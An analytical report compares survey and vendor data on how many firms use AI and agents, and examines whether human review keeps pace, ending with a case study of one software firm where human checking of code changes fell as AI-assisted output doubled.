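Overseeing an agent requires much the same habits that the ONS asks firms about under KPIs and targets. KPIs show how often an invoice agent makes mistakes compared with the clerks, and a target sets the error rate at which the firm would stop the agent. Firms also need continuous improvement, which here means finding out why a wrong payment went through and changing the agent's limits. If firms without these habits adopt later, late adopters may also oversee agents poorly. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured oversight.

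The ONS figures suggest that nearly all the worst-managed firms are late adopters of AI, but that most late adopters are ordinary firms, so late adoption is a poor sign of weak management in any single case. Among 1,000 firms, about 90 would use AI at roughly the 2023 rate of 9%. Of the 100 worst-managed firms, 98 would not use it. Those 98 would make up about 11% of the 910 non-users, while the other two would make up about 2% of users.

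In 2023 a firm usually had to take some initiative to use AI, which helped keep the worst-managed firms from adopting it. Agents that arrive inside software a firm already owns require much less initiative. The firms least used to measuring their own work could therefore acquire agents without getting better at checking them.

A high management score does not guarantee good oversight either. Many KPIs measure volume, and a firm that tracks invoices processed per day but not invoices paid wrongly may push its reviewers to approve drafts faster. Letting each site choose its own tools may speed up adoption, but it makes it harder for headquarters to know which agents are running. The older American factories let their monitoring slip after they brought in AI. Data on firms' actual controls would test the inference more directly than any management score, and such data exist for some small firms.

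## US and international business surveys: how many firms use AI and agents

About 9% of British firms used AI in 2023. US surveys from late 2025 found higher but widely varying rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of them for the Federal Reserve. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used it that November. Both surveys cover AI in general. McKinsey, a consulting company, asks about agents separately, and its 2026 results show large companies pulling ahead of smaller ones.

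### Counting firms or counting workers

Large firms use AI more often than small ones, so the employment-weighted rate is higher than the firm-weighted rate. Suppose AI is used by 16% of 900 firms with 10 workers each and by 36% of 100 firms with 300 workers each. Then 18% of all firms use AI, but those firms employ about 31% of all workers.

- Counting firms, 144 small ones and 36 large ones use AI. That makes 180 out of 1,000, or 18%.
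- Counting workers, the small users employ 1,440 people and the large users employ 10,800. That makes 12,240 out of 39,000, or 31%.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analyzed US Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

Weighting by employment therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. The table suggests that the makeup of the samples and the choice between counting firms and counting workers cannot be the main reasons for the gap, although Allen, writing shortly before the Bureau released these data, thought they probably were. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with Census rates of AI use, averaged over six surveys up to October 4, 2026, from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*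 (Willison, 2026).

| Workers in the firm | Share of US firms | Share of US workers | Share of Census respondents | Share of Atlanta Fed respondents | Firms using AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

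Even if every firm with at least 250 workers used AI, and smaller firms used it at the rates in the last column, which are higher than a year earlier, firms with AI would employ about 68% of workers, well short of 78%. The two surveys must therefore give different adoption rates for firms of the same size.

Weighting each group's AI use in the table by its share of workers gives an overall rate of about 34% for autumn 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because the very largest companies use AI most and the table groups them with firms of 250 workers.

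### How the Census Bureau counts

The U.S. Census Bureau's figures come from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers and divides it into six panels of about 200,000, according to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It sends the questions to one panel every two weeks, so each business receives them once every 12 weeks. The survey excludes farms, railroads, religious organizations and government bodies, among others.

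The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. During the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added a special set of questions about AI, about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%. The Bureau adjusts for this by giving more weight to answers from kinds of firms that reply less often. It groups firms by state, sector and three size classes. The largest size class starts at 20 workers, so it includes both firms with 25 workers and firms with 25,000.

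This correction works only if the firms that answered resemble those in the same group that didn't. For example, if 18% of the firms that answered used AI but 25% of the others did, the true rate would be 24.3%. The true rate could equally be lower than the survey's estimate. The Bureau's published margins of error cover only random sampling error, and a bigger sample would not fix this problem. Still, the Bureau asks everyone the same question in the same way every two weeks, so its figures are better evidence of change over time than of the exact level.

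On that measure, AI use is growing steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a data consultancy's running compilation of the Census figures, shows the national rate rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. Firms also predict their own use quite well. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed (2026), just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did by the second quarter of 2026.

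AI use is lowest among firms with five to nine workers, at 21.1%. The rate is 23.3% among firms with one to four workers, about the same as among firms with 20 to 49. Bonney and colleagues call this a J-shaped pattern. It may arise because many of the smallest firms are young, and young firms use AI more.

AI use has also grown at different times in firms of different sizes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 AI use rose among firms with at least 20 workers and did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 workers used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Use has since begun to rise among the smallest firms too, but the gap between them and the largest group was still about 17 points in the autumn.

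The differences between sectors are larger. In early May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector (which includes publishing and software) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. The sector figures leave out businesses that operate in more than one sector, which probably excludes many of the biggest companies. In information, finance and professional services, between 50% and 60% of very large firms used AI.

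*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that most firms that use AI (57%) do so in three business functions or fewer. Sales and marketing is the most common function, at 52% of all AI-using firms, and production and distribution are among the least common.

### Two changes of wording

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. On November 17 it began to ask about use "in any of its business functions". Allen's figures imply that about 9.6% of firms answered yes in September and 17.3% in November. Nearly all of the jump came from the new question. Some of it could be real growth, because the federal government shutdown kept the Bureau from collecting data for the six weeks in between. But the rate had been rising by only about four percentage points a year, which would add less than one point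 in two months.

The new question made the biggest proportional difference where firms use AI for something other than their main product. In manufacturing, the rate rose from nearly 5% to about 12%. A furniture maker that used AI only to write its catalogue would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The rate rose by a smaller proportion, from about 23% to 33%, in professional services such as law and consulting, where documents are the product.

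The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that the term used to be AI, and gives more examples. Willison, a software developer, wondered whether the new name would confuse firms, but so far it seems not to have. The reported rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

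All three versions of the question list virtual agents as an example of AI. A firm whose only AI is a customer service agent should therefore answer yes, but so should a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its letters, so a yes does not show which kind of AI a firm uses.

### What executives report

For its Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed instead finds senior executives, calls them to confirm who they are, and invites them to join a panel that answers questions online every month. About 1,000 do so, and 70% of them are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The bank deliberately does not pay them, because paid surveys of executives attract many people who falsely claim to be executives. One study put their share as high as 80%.

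For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The 78% figure comes from the American answers. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and Macquarie University in Sydney ran the panels in the other three countries. Nicholas Bloom, who helped run the Mumbai experiment, is one of the researchers.

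On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The most common use was generating text, followed by making images and other visual content and by processing data with machine learning. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and older firms were less likely. One study did not find the link with productivity among British firms in 2023, but it adjusted for management quality and used productivity figures from three years earlier.

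More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. American workers who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

The low reported impact makes sense if firms use AI lightly. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. If AI cut the time needed for that work by a quarter, it would save about 20 minutes, or just under 1% of a 40-hour week. A finance chief would not notice such a small saving in annual sales. The answers are poor evidence that AI does nothing for heavy users, who are a minority within the 69%.

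### Why firms of the same size give different answers

The Census Bureau's 32% and the Atlanta Fed's 78% are both weighted by employment, but they still differ by 46 points. Allen suggests several reasons for the gap, and the available data cannot separate them cleanly.

The most concrete explanation is what firms count as using AI. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 54% of the labor force worked at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots and agents. Another 24% worked at firms that reported only other kinds of AI, such as machine learning for data analysis. An owner who answers the Census Bureau may not count the fraud filter in the company's payment system as "using AI". The Bureau also designed its original question to catch only significant use, and Allen suspects that firms that had answered it before kept the stricter meaning in mind.

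Measured rates of AI adoption depend heavily on what counts as use. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), a survey of Texas executives, reports that 66% of 313 firms used AI in May 2026. Most of those users were only testing it or had only a small share of staff using it regularly. Just 43 firms, about 14% of respondents, had many employees using AI regularly, and 27 of those, about 9% of respondents, had built it into their core processes.

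Differences in what respondents know may also contribute to the gap. The Census Bureau's request can reach someone who doesn't know what the marketing department does. Between 10% and 11% of respondents said they did not know whether the business used AI. If all of those firms used it, the firm-weighted rate would rise from 18% to about 29%, so lack of knowledge could explain part of the gap but not most of it. Senior executives, by contrast, often face pressure to show that their company is keeping up, which could lead some to report AI use that hardly exists.

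Surveys also differ in who agrees to take part. Executives who join a central bank's panel and answer every month are probably more organized than average, and better-managed firms use more AI. Payment records have a similar weakness. According to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but the data come from customers of one payments company, Ramp.

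The third survey in Allen's comparison covers workers instead of firms. It found that about 41% of the US labor force used generative AI for work in November 2025, so at least roughly 41% of workers must have been at firms with some AI use. The Census Bureau's 32% is too low to include all of them, in part because some employees use AI without their firm formally adopting it. The share of workers at firms with any AI use was therefore probably between 41% and 78%. Allen treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work and the Census Bureau's 18% as the best estimate of the share of businesses that have adopted it. That seems right, although a 10% response rate leaves real doubt about the 18%.

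British surveys differ in the same way. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone between January and April 2026 for its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). It found that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The ONS found that 35% of firms with at least ten workers used AI, up from 12% in 2023, and that the average user had only 1.6 kinds of AI tool, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026).

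But the British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, reported in March that 54% of firms used AI, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Weighting by employment cannot explain the difference, because about 94% of the firms surveyed were small or medium-sized. Most of it must come from who answers and what they count as AI. Only differences within a single survey are therefore useful for comparing firms.

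### Agents in large and smaller companies

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people around the world between May 4 and June 8, 2026, for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Respondents reported how far their organizations had got with agents in each of 11 business functions, such as marketing, IT and human resources. The definition of agents excluded simple chatbots. The table shows the furthest stage each respondent reported in any function.

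| Furthest stage with agents | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2025 | Revenue of $1 billion or more, 2026 | Smaller revenue, 2025 | Smaller revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling, or beyond | 27% | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Experimenting or piloting | 43% | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| No use of agents | 30% | 27% | 42% | 41% |

The gap between large and smaller companies in scaling agents tripled in a year, from 6 to 18 percentage points, while the gap in using agents at all barely changed, from 12 to 14. Most of the large companies' progress seems to have come from expanding existing trials. Smaller companies were as likely to be running trials as a year earlier, but no more likely to have moved beyond them.

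This fits the threshold model, since a trial avoids most of the fixed cost that keeps smaller companies from going further. Running costs look like a weaker explanation, because about one in five respondents said these costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and the share was similar across company sizes.

The levels in the table are too high for firms in general. Nearly nine in ten McKinsey respondents said their organization regularly used AI, but only 20.6% of US employers told the Census Bureau in the same weeks that they did. The McKinsey survey mostly reaches people who know and care about AI, and 72% of those who described their own use of AI tools were senior managers or above. It also counts individuals, several of whom may work for the same company, so "40%" means 40% of respondents from large companies, not 40% of large companies.

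The "smaller" group also includes both cafés and companies with revenue of $900 million, which may have thousands of employees. The 22% figure is therefore weak evidence about small firms. In the first British government survey, in 2025, agents were the AI technology that adopters used least, according to Technopolis Group, a research company that worked on the survey.

Asking about the furthest stage in any function also favors large companies. Suppose each department at any company has a 5% chance of scaling agents. A company with three departments would have a 14% chance of scaling agents somewhere, compared with 43% for one with 11 departments. Allen makes a similar point about AI in general, since a larger workforce makes it more likely that someone uses it. McKinsey's figures for single functions are much lower, with no more than 12% of all respondents reporting that agents had reached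 the scaling stage in any one function.

But this effect cannot easily explain why the gap grew. If departments everywhere had become more likely to scale agents, the share of smaller companies scaling them would also have risen, and it did not. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. With 595 respondents from large companies, the margin of error on the 40% would be about 4 points either way if the sample were random. A change in who answered is still a possible explanation, though McKinsey reports that the 2025 and 2026 samples were similar enough to compare. It also found the same pattern among the 552 people who took part in both years, although it mentions this check only in its discussion of job losses.

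A bigger concern is that respondents may understand "scaling" differently. McKinsey treats it as the stage after piloting, but one manager may use the word for an agent that handles every invoice and another for a license that 500 people have and few use. Large companies may simply have become more willing to describe their projects as scaling in a year when investors and boards kept asking about agents.

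McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, so it benefits if executives believe their rivals are moving ahead. Its report recommends redesigning workflows and setting up an office to drive the change, both of which consultancies can help with. But the report also includes results that don't help it sell that advice. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organization's operating profit, the same share as in 2025, and 6% credited AI with 5% or more of that profit and called its impact significant. McKinsey's commercial interest is a reason to doubt the levels it reports and its advice more than the direction of the change.

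One year of widening does not show that the gap between larger and smaller firms will last. The threshold model implies that it will shrink once the gain per worker is high enough for smaller firms to follow. Smaller companies that have not moved beyond trials could be a few months from that point, or they could lack the management time to go further. More surveys could distinguish these two explanations only if they followed the same companies for several years.

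### What agents may do without approval

None of the surveys compared here records what agents may do without a person's approval. The Atlanta Fed and its partners ask which kinds of AI a firm uses, how many hours executives use it, and what effect it has. The Census Bureau's special questions covered 15 business functions, training, changes in workflow and reasons for not using AI. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Bureau plans to add questions on generative AI and hiring to its regular survey, but the questions described there do not cover agents' permissions.

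McKinsey asked whether organizations had decided how and when a person must check a model's output, and whether they were working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. The 6% of respondents who reported the largest profits from AI were more likely than others to say yes to both. This is mildly encouraging, since these respondents were also 2.7 times as likely to be scaling agents. But there were only 92 of them, they judged their own companies, and a rule requiring human checks may not be strict. The British government's survey also covers AI policies and human oversight, and separate surveys of AI governance go into more detail.

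Two companies that both report "scaling agents" can differ in how much human approval their agents need, which matters most for oversight. One might let an agent draft invoices for a supervisor to approve, while the other lets an agent pay suppliers. A survey could distinguish them by asking which of the four levels of human approval in IMDA's guidance applies. The question should be about the company's agent with the widest permissions, because an average would hide the agent most likely to cause harm.

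Some firms could not reliably answer even that question. A Texas lender told the Dallas Fed that much of the AI it used came through its vendors, and that its employees were only beginning to realize this. A personal services firm reported using AI because its point-of-sale system had started to include it.

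## OpenAI's business customers: the widening gap in agent use

Surveys depend on what managers remember and what they count as "scaling" an agent. A vendor's usage records avoid both problems because they log how much text its models generate for each customer. OpenAI publishes such figures for ChatGPT Enterprise, its contract-based business plan, which now includes the agent Codex. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top 10% of customers by usage generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user as typical customers in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June.

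The ratio includes text from the chatbot as well as from agents, so it measures agent use only indirectly. It also leaves out firms that buy no AI or buy it elsewhere. Only about a quarter of US firms tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, so a typical customer in this data is unusual among US firms.

### How OpenAI ranks its customers

Each month OpenAI ranks all its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms", a label that refers to heavy use, not high productivity. "Typical firms" are those between the 45th and 55th percentiles.

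Because OpenAI makes a new ranking every month, the heavy users of June may not be the heavy users of January. A retailer might have agents rewrite its inventory software in January, and a bank might have them rewrite its payment software in June, with each firm in the top tenth only for that month. The ratio can therefore rise without any one firm staying ahead. Only figures that follow the same firms over time could show whether the leading firms are pulling away, as OpenAI says they are. Many of them probably do stay ahead, since a firm that has connected agents to its systems has little reason to disconnect them.

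Dividing by active users also favors firms where a few people use AI a great deal. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers who generate 1,000 units of text each. If it also gives ChatGPT to 900 clerks who generate 50 units each, its total output rises by 45%, but its output per active user falls from 1,000 to 145, which could drop it out of the top tenth.

The gap widened even though typical firms' use grew about 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold over the year, depending on the industry. If their use grew at a steady 2.3-fold a year, it would have grown about 1.4-fold between January and June, which would mean that the top tenth's use per person grew about 4.5-fold in those five months. The gap in June was largest in information and technology (11.7 times) and smallest in manufacturing (5.3 times). OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the figures, reports that the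 gap also appears across company sizes.

### Why the May figures are a different series

OpenAI's earlier reports give smaller gaps, which appear to be an earlier stage of the same trend. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) found that heavy users sent twice as many messages per paid account as typical ones. In OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* (2026), published in May, firms at the 95th percentile used 3.5 times as many tokens per worker as typical firms, up from twice as many in April 2025. The August figure of 8.3 compares the whole top tenth with typical firms and counts tokens per active user. Because the three reports use different measures, their figures do not show how fast the gap grew.

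For the same set of firms, the size of the gap depends on which group is compared with the median. The 95th percentile is a single position in the ranking, and half of the top tenth lies above it. If use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the top tenth averages 8.3 times the median, the firm at the 95th percentile uses about 6.4 times the median.

The May report is more useful for understanding what firms that use AI heavily do differently. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap. If OpenAI split the gap proportionally, workers at these firms sent about 1.6 times as many messages, and each message led to about 2.2 times as much text. The difference was largest for Codex, where these firms sent 16 times as many messages per worker.

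### How much of the text comes from agents

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of accounts in the 28 days to June 11, 2026.

| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

These shares imply that the average Codex user in an organization generated about ten times as much text on Codex as the average user generated on ChatGPT. Among individuals, the ratio was at least 20. OpenAI's staff know the models well, face no limits on use and get plenty of training, so their use shows what happens when there are almost no barriers and is a poor guide to other companies.

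Agents are the most likely cause of the widening gap between heavy users and typical firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and other non-agentic tools generated the vast majority of enterprise customers' tokens until March 2026. By June, the agentic tool Codex generated 64%. The gap tripled over roughly the same months.

But agents generate more text than chatbots for the same job, which inflates the gap. Suppose an agent uses ten times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, and workers at two firms each do 100 tasks with AI. If one firm gives 5 tasks to agents and the other gives them 50, the first uses as many tokens as 145 chatbot tasks would, and the second as many as 550. The second firm looks 3.8 times as intensive, although both did the same amount of work with AI. Some of the jump from 2.6 to 8.3 must reflect this switch to agents.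 OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

A switch to agents matters for oversight even when it produces no extra work, because agents act on company systems. In June, 21% of active users at heavy-use firms used plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms. Plugins can connect an agent to a company's data and tools, such as its customer records. For skills, which are reusable instructions for a task, the figures were 19% and 3%. OpenAI says heavy-use firms set clear rules about where agents can operate and how people review risky decisions, but it gives no data for this.

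Agent use is also spreading fastest in work that is hard to check. Between February and the summer, the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales and recruiting, but only 5-fold in engineering. According to OpenAI, programmers can test an agent's code, whereas much other office work has no clear criteria for a correct result. Legal use grew from a very low base, and in June the average legal user still got only 1.9% of their tokens from Codex. A few heavy users raised Codex's share of all legal users' tokens to 17.6%.

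Some departments also give agents work that their own staff may not be able to check. In design departments, coding accounts for almost 60% of the messages people send to agents. A designer can see whether a web page looks right, but may not notice that it exposes customer data.

The heaviest users show how much agent work there could be to review. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours in total, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work by using several agents at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day reviewing those 71 hours would have less than seven minutes for each. Most organizations are far from this point, since about two-thirds of their Codex users never ran two agents at once during the week before June 11.

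### Which companies buy ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji, who is OpenAI's chief economist, and his colleagues matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts with the financial records of US public companies. The buyers were much larger than other public companies. In 2024, the median buyer had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the rest. The median research and development budget was $113 million for buyers and $10 million for the rest.

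Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than other public companies to sign up in a given year, and those in the top 5% of their own industry were 11.3 points more likely. The true differences are probably bigger, because the researchers kept only a random sample of buyers to protect commercially sensitive information. They also could not see which of the "non-buyers" used another vendor's AI.

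Companies that had invested more in the way they work by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were also more likely to buy. The researchers estimated this investment from each company's accumulated spending per employee on sales, administration and similar overheads, a rough measure that economists use. The result fits the British evidence on management. However, the link halved and lost statistical significance when the researchers left out technology and research-heavy industries, so part of it may only reflect the kind of business these companies are in.

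Larger buyers used ChatGPT less per employee because a smaller share of their staff were active users. Each active user sent about as many messages as those at smaller buyers. OpenAI's monthly ranking does not capture this difference because it includes only active users. A company of 20,000 people in which 200 programmers use Codex all day could therefore rank as a heavy user even if most of its staff have never used an agent.

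Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI could widen the differences between firms, even though all firms can buy the same models, because large companies with more past investment adopt earlier and may be better placed to fit AI into their work. Their data support only the claim about earlier adoption. Companies that used ChatGPT more had higher market value and revenue per employee, but revenue per employee did not reliably predict usage in a regression that adjusted for other financial differences. These results don't show that using ChatGPT made any company more productive.

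### How much of the output comes from heavy users

OpenAI's ratio can be turned into a rough measure of concentration. Take ten firms with 100 active users each, and let the nine lighter users generate one unit of text per person, or 900 in total. At the January ratio, the heavy user generates 260 units, which is 22% of all the text. At the June ratio, it generates 830 units, or 48%. More generally, if the heavy user generates *r* times as much per person, its share is

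*r* / (*r* + 9).

Assuming that the other nine tenths of firms average typical use is not exactly right, because firms just below the top tenth use more than typical firms and those at the bottom use less. But the error makes little difference. With the bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the share rises from about 23% to 44%. The number of users has a much larger effect, as the table shows.

| Active users at a heavy user, relative to other firms | Share of output, January | Share of output, June |
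|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 13% | 32% |
| The same | 22% | 48% |
| Twice as many | 37% | 65% |

OpenAI does not publish the number of users in each group, so the June share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. In every row, though, the share rises by at least 19 percentage points in five months.

These shares cover only text generated for OpenAI's enterprise customers. A firm that looks typical at OpenAI might do most of its programming with an agent from Anthropic, which focused on businesses and coding tools early on. If many firms split their work this way, OpenAI's ratio exaggerates the gap between firms. But counting firms that use no agents would show that agent use is more concentrated across the whole economy than among OpenAI's customers.

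Like McKinsey, OpenAI profits if customers believe they are falling behind. In its August announcement, OpenAI advises business leaders to close the gap by using agents more widely, and it offers customers a benchmark of their own use. Capelouto (2026) reported in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* that OpenAI was trying to win more corporate customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI chose when to publish and what to compare, and a vendor would be less eager to publicize a narrowing gap. These incentives are a reason to want figures from other vendors, but not to suspect that OpenAI invented its own. Even Chatterji told Capelouto that measuring the return on AI spending was "frankly difficult to do".

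OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on December 2, shows that use has kept growing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April 20 and November 22, requests to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. These are averages, so they cannot show whether the gap between firms has widened or narrowed since June.

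### Does slow diffusion give institutions time to adapt?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. It takes time to turn new models into useful products, change people's habits, and rearrange how organizations work. US factories needed nearly 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers of AI tools may have to learn it separately in each organization.

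Caution further slows adoption where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of no use for an early warning. Regulators and hospitals respond to such failures by demanding more evidence.

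The argument matters for oversight because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. If deployment is gradual, firms, courts and regulators can notice problems and respond while the damage is still limited. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that diffusion requires people to use a tool, not just have access to it.

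OpenAI's data partly support them. More than a year after Codex first appeared, fewer than 1% of individual users had used it in the previous four weeks. Better models also do not seem to drive use strongly. Across 19 types of department, OpenAI found a correlation of 0.34 between how much a new model improved at a department's kind of work and how much faster that department's use of advanced models grew. That correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and with 19 departments it could easily be due to chance.

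But some firms can change very fast even when the average changes slowly. If the top tenth generated about half of all the text by June, those firms had months, not decades, to adapt their oversight. Whether slow diffusion helps therefore depends on who has to adapt. Schools, tax systems and employment law have to adapt to changes across the whole economy, so the average is the right measure for them. A firm's review procedures have to keep up with its own agents, whatever its competitors are doing.

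Mistakes at firms that use agents heavily can also affect firms that use none. The gap is widest in information and technology, where many companies sell software to firms in other sectors. If one of them ships faulty code that its agents wrote and nobody checked properly, a small retailer with no agents could be harmed.

The comparison with electricity may also be misleading. Johnston and colleagues point out that factory owners had to rebuild their plants to use electricity, whereas a firm can try a new way of working with agents at relatively low cost. OpenAI's own legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026, but Codex generated about 20% of their tokens by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was training staff to use it at the time, and few companies could move so quickly, but the example shows that office work can change far faster than a factory floor.

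Late adopters could also start in large numbers at once. Chatterji and colleagues grouped customers by the quarter they signed up and found that use accelerated in every group in early 2026. Something that affected all customers, perhaps better models or products, mattered more than how long each had been learning. Chatterji expects today's slower firms to catch up once the gains are proven, as he told Capelouto slower firms did with the internet. If they catch up within a few months of one another, auditors and regulators will have much less time to prepare than the slow start suggests.

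Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that generating a lot of text does not mean a firm has handed over control. In a note from autumn 2026, Narayanan argues that firms can delegate any task they can specify, but people still do the work that connects the tasks. This makes people a bottleneck, which he welcomes because it keeps them in control as long as a process has enough points at which someone can step in. That condition is the weak part of the argument for heavy users, because a firm under pressure to produce more can remove the bottleneck by approving work without reading it. This change would not be visible in token counts.

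Narayanan (2026) accepts in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is right only if there is no sudden break, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. In his autumn note, he identifies fully automated AI development as the point where human control could fail, and suggests that regulating it would be more practical than limiting computing power. This applies more to AI developers' use of their own agents than to ordinary companies.

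Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. But they also say that institutions need serious reform, and that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defense. The time that gradual change allows helps only if firms and institutions use it, and heavy users need to act first. Vendors can already identify these firms. An auditor could ask a client for the benchmark that OpenAI offers its enterprise customers, and plan more checks if the client ranked near the top.

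## A firm that told its developers to double their output with AI

OpenAI's figures show how much text a firm's agents generate but not whether anyone checks it. Software companies can track both, because their systems log who proposed and who reviewed each code change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, but by then people were reviewing only 68% of changes, down from 89%.

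### How much AI contributed

The firm measured progress toward the goal in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before they go into the product. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI may not account for all of this growth. Developers started using the company's AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, in different months, and some never did, so He and colleagues could compare them. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a 1.25-fold increase (1.5-fold growth divided by 1.2-fold). The researchers counted any use of either tool, so although both can work as agents, the results concern AI coding tools in general.

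The estimated gain by April 2026 was about 1.5-fold. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. This method misses any gain that reached everyone at once, such as from better models, so AI's full effect could be as large as 2.09-fold, though it could also be smaller. The average gain over all the months after developers started ranges from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

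Output roughly tripled among the quarter of developers who used AI most and did not rise among the lightest users, although productive developers may simply use more AI. Output rose 44% in code repositories started in 2022 or later and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain is small enough to be due to chance. Even well-managed firms may therefore have less reason to adopt AI quickly if they have a lot of old code.

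The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure whether the added code was useful.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, which covered about 19% of pull requests before the order and 84% by the end. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

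These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

A simple formula describes the squeeze:

share of changes carefully checked = reviewer hours / (changes × hours per check).

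Checking 800 changes a week at half an hour each takes 400 hours. If the number of changes doubles to 1,600, the same 400 hours cover half of them, or allow 15 minutes for each. If the changes are also larger and need 45 minutes each, 400 hours cover only a third.

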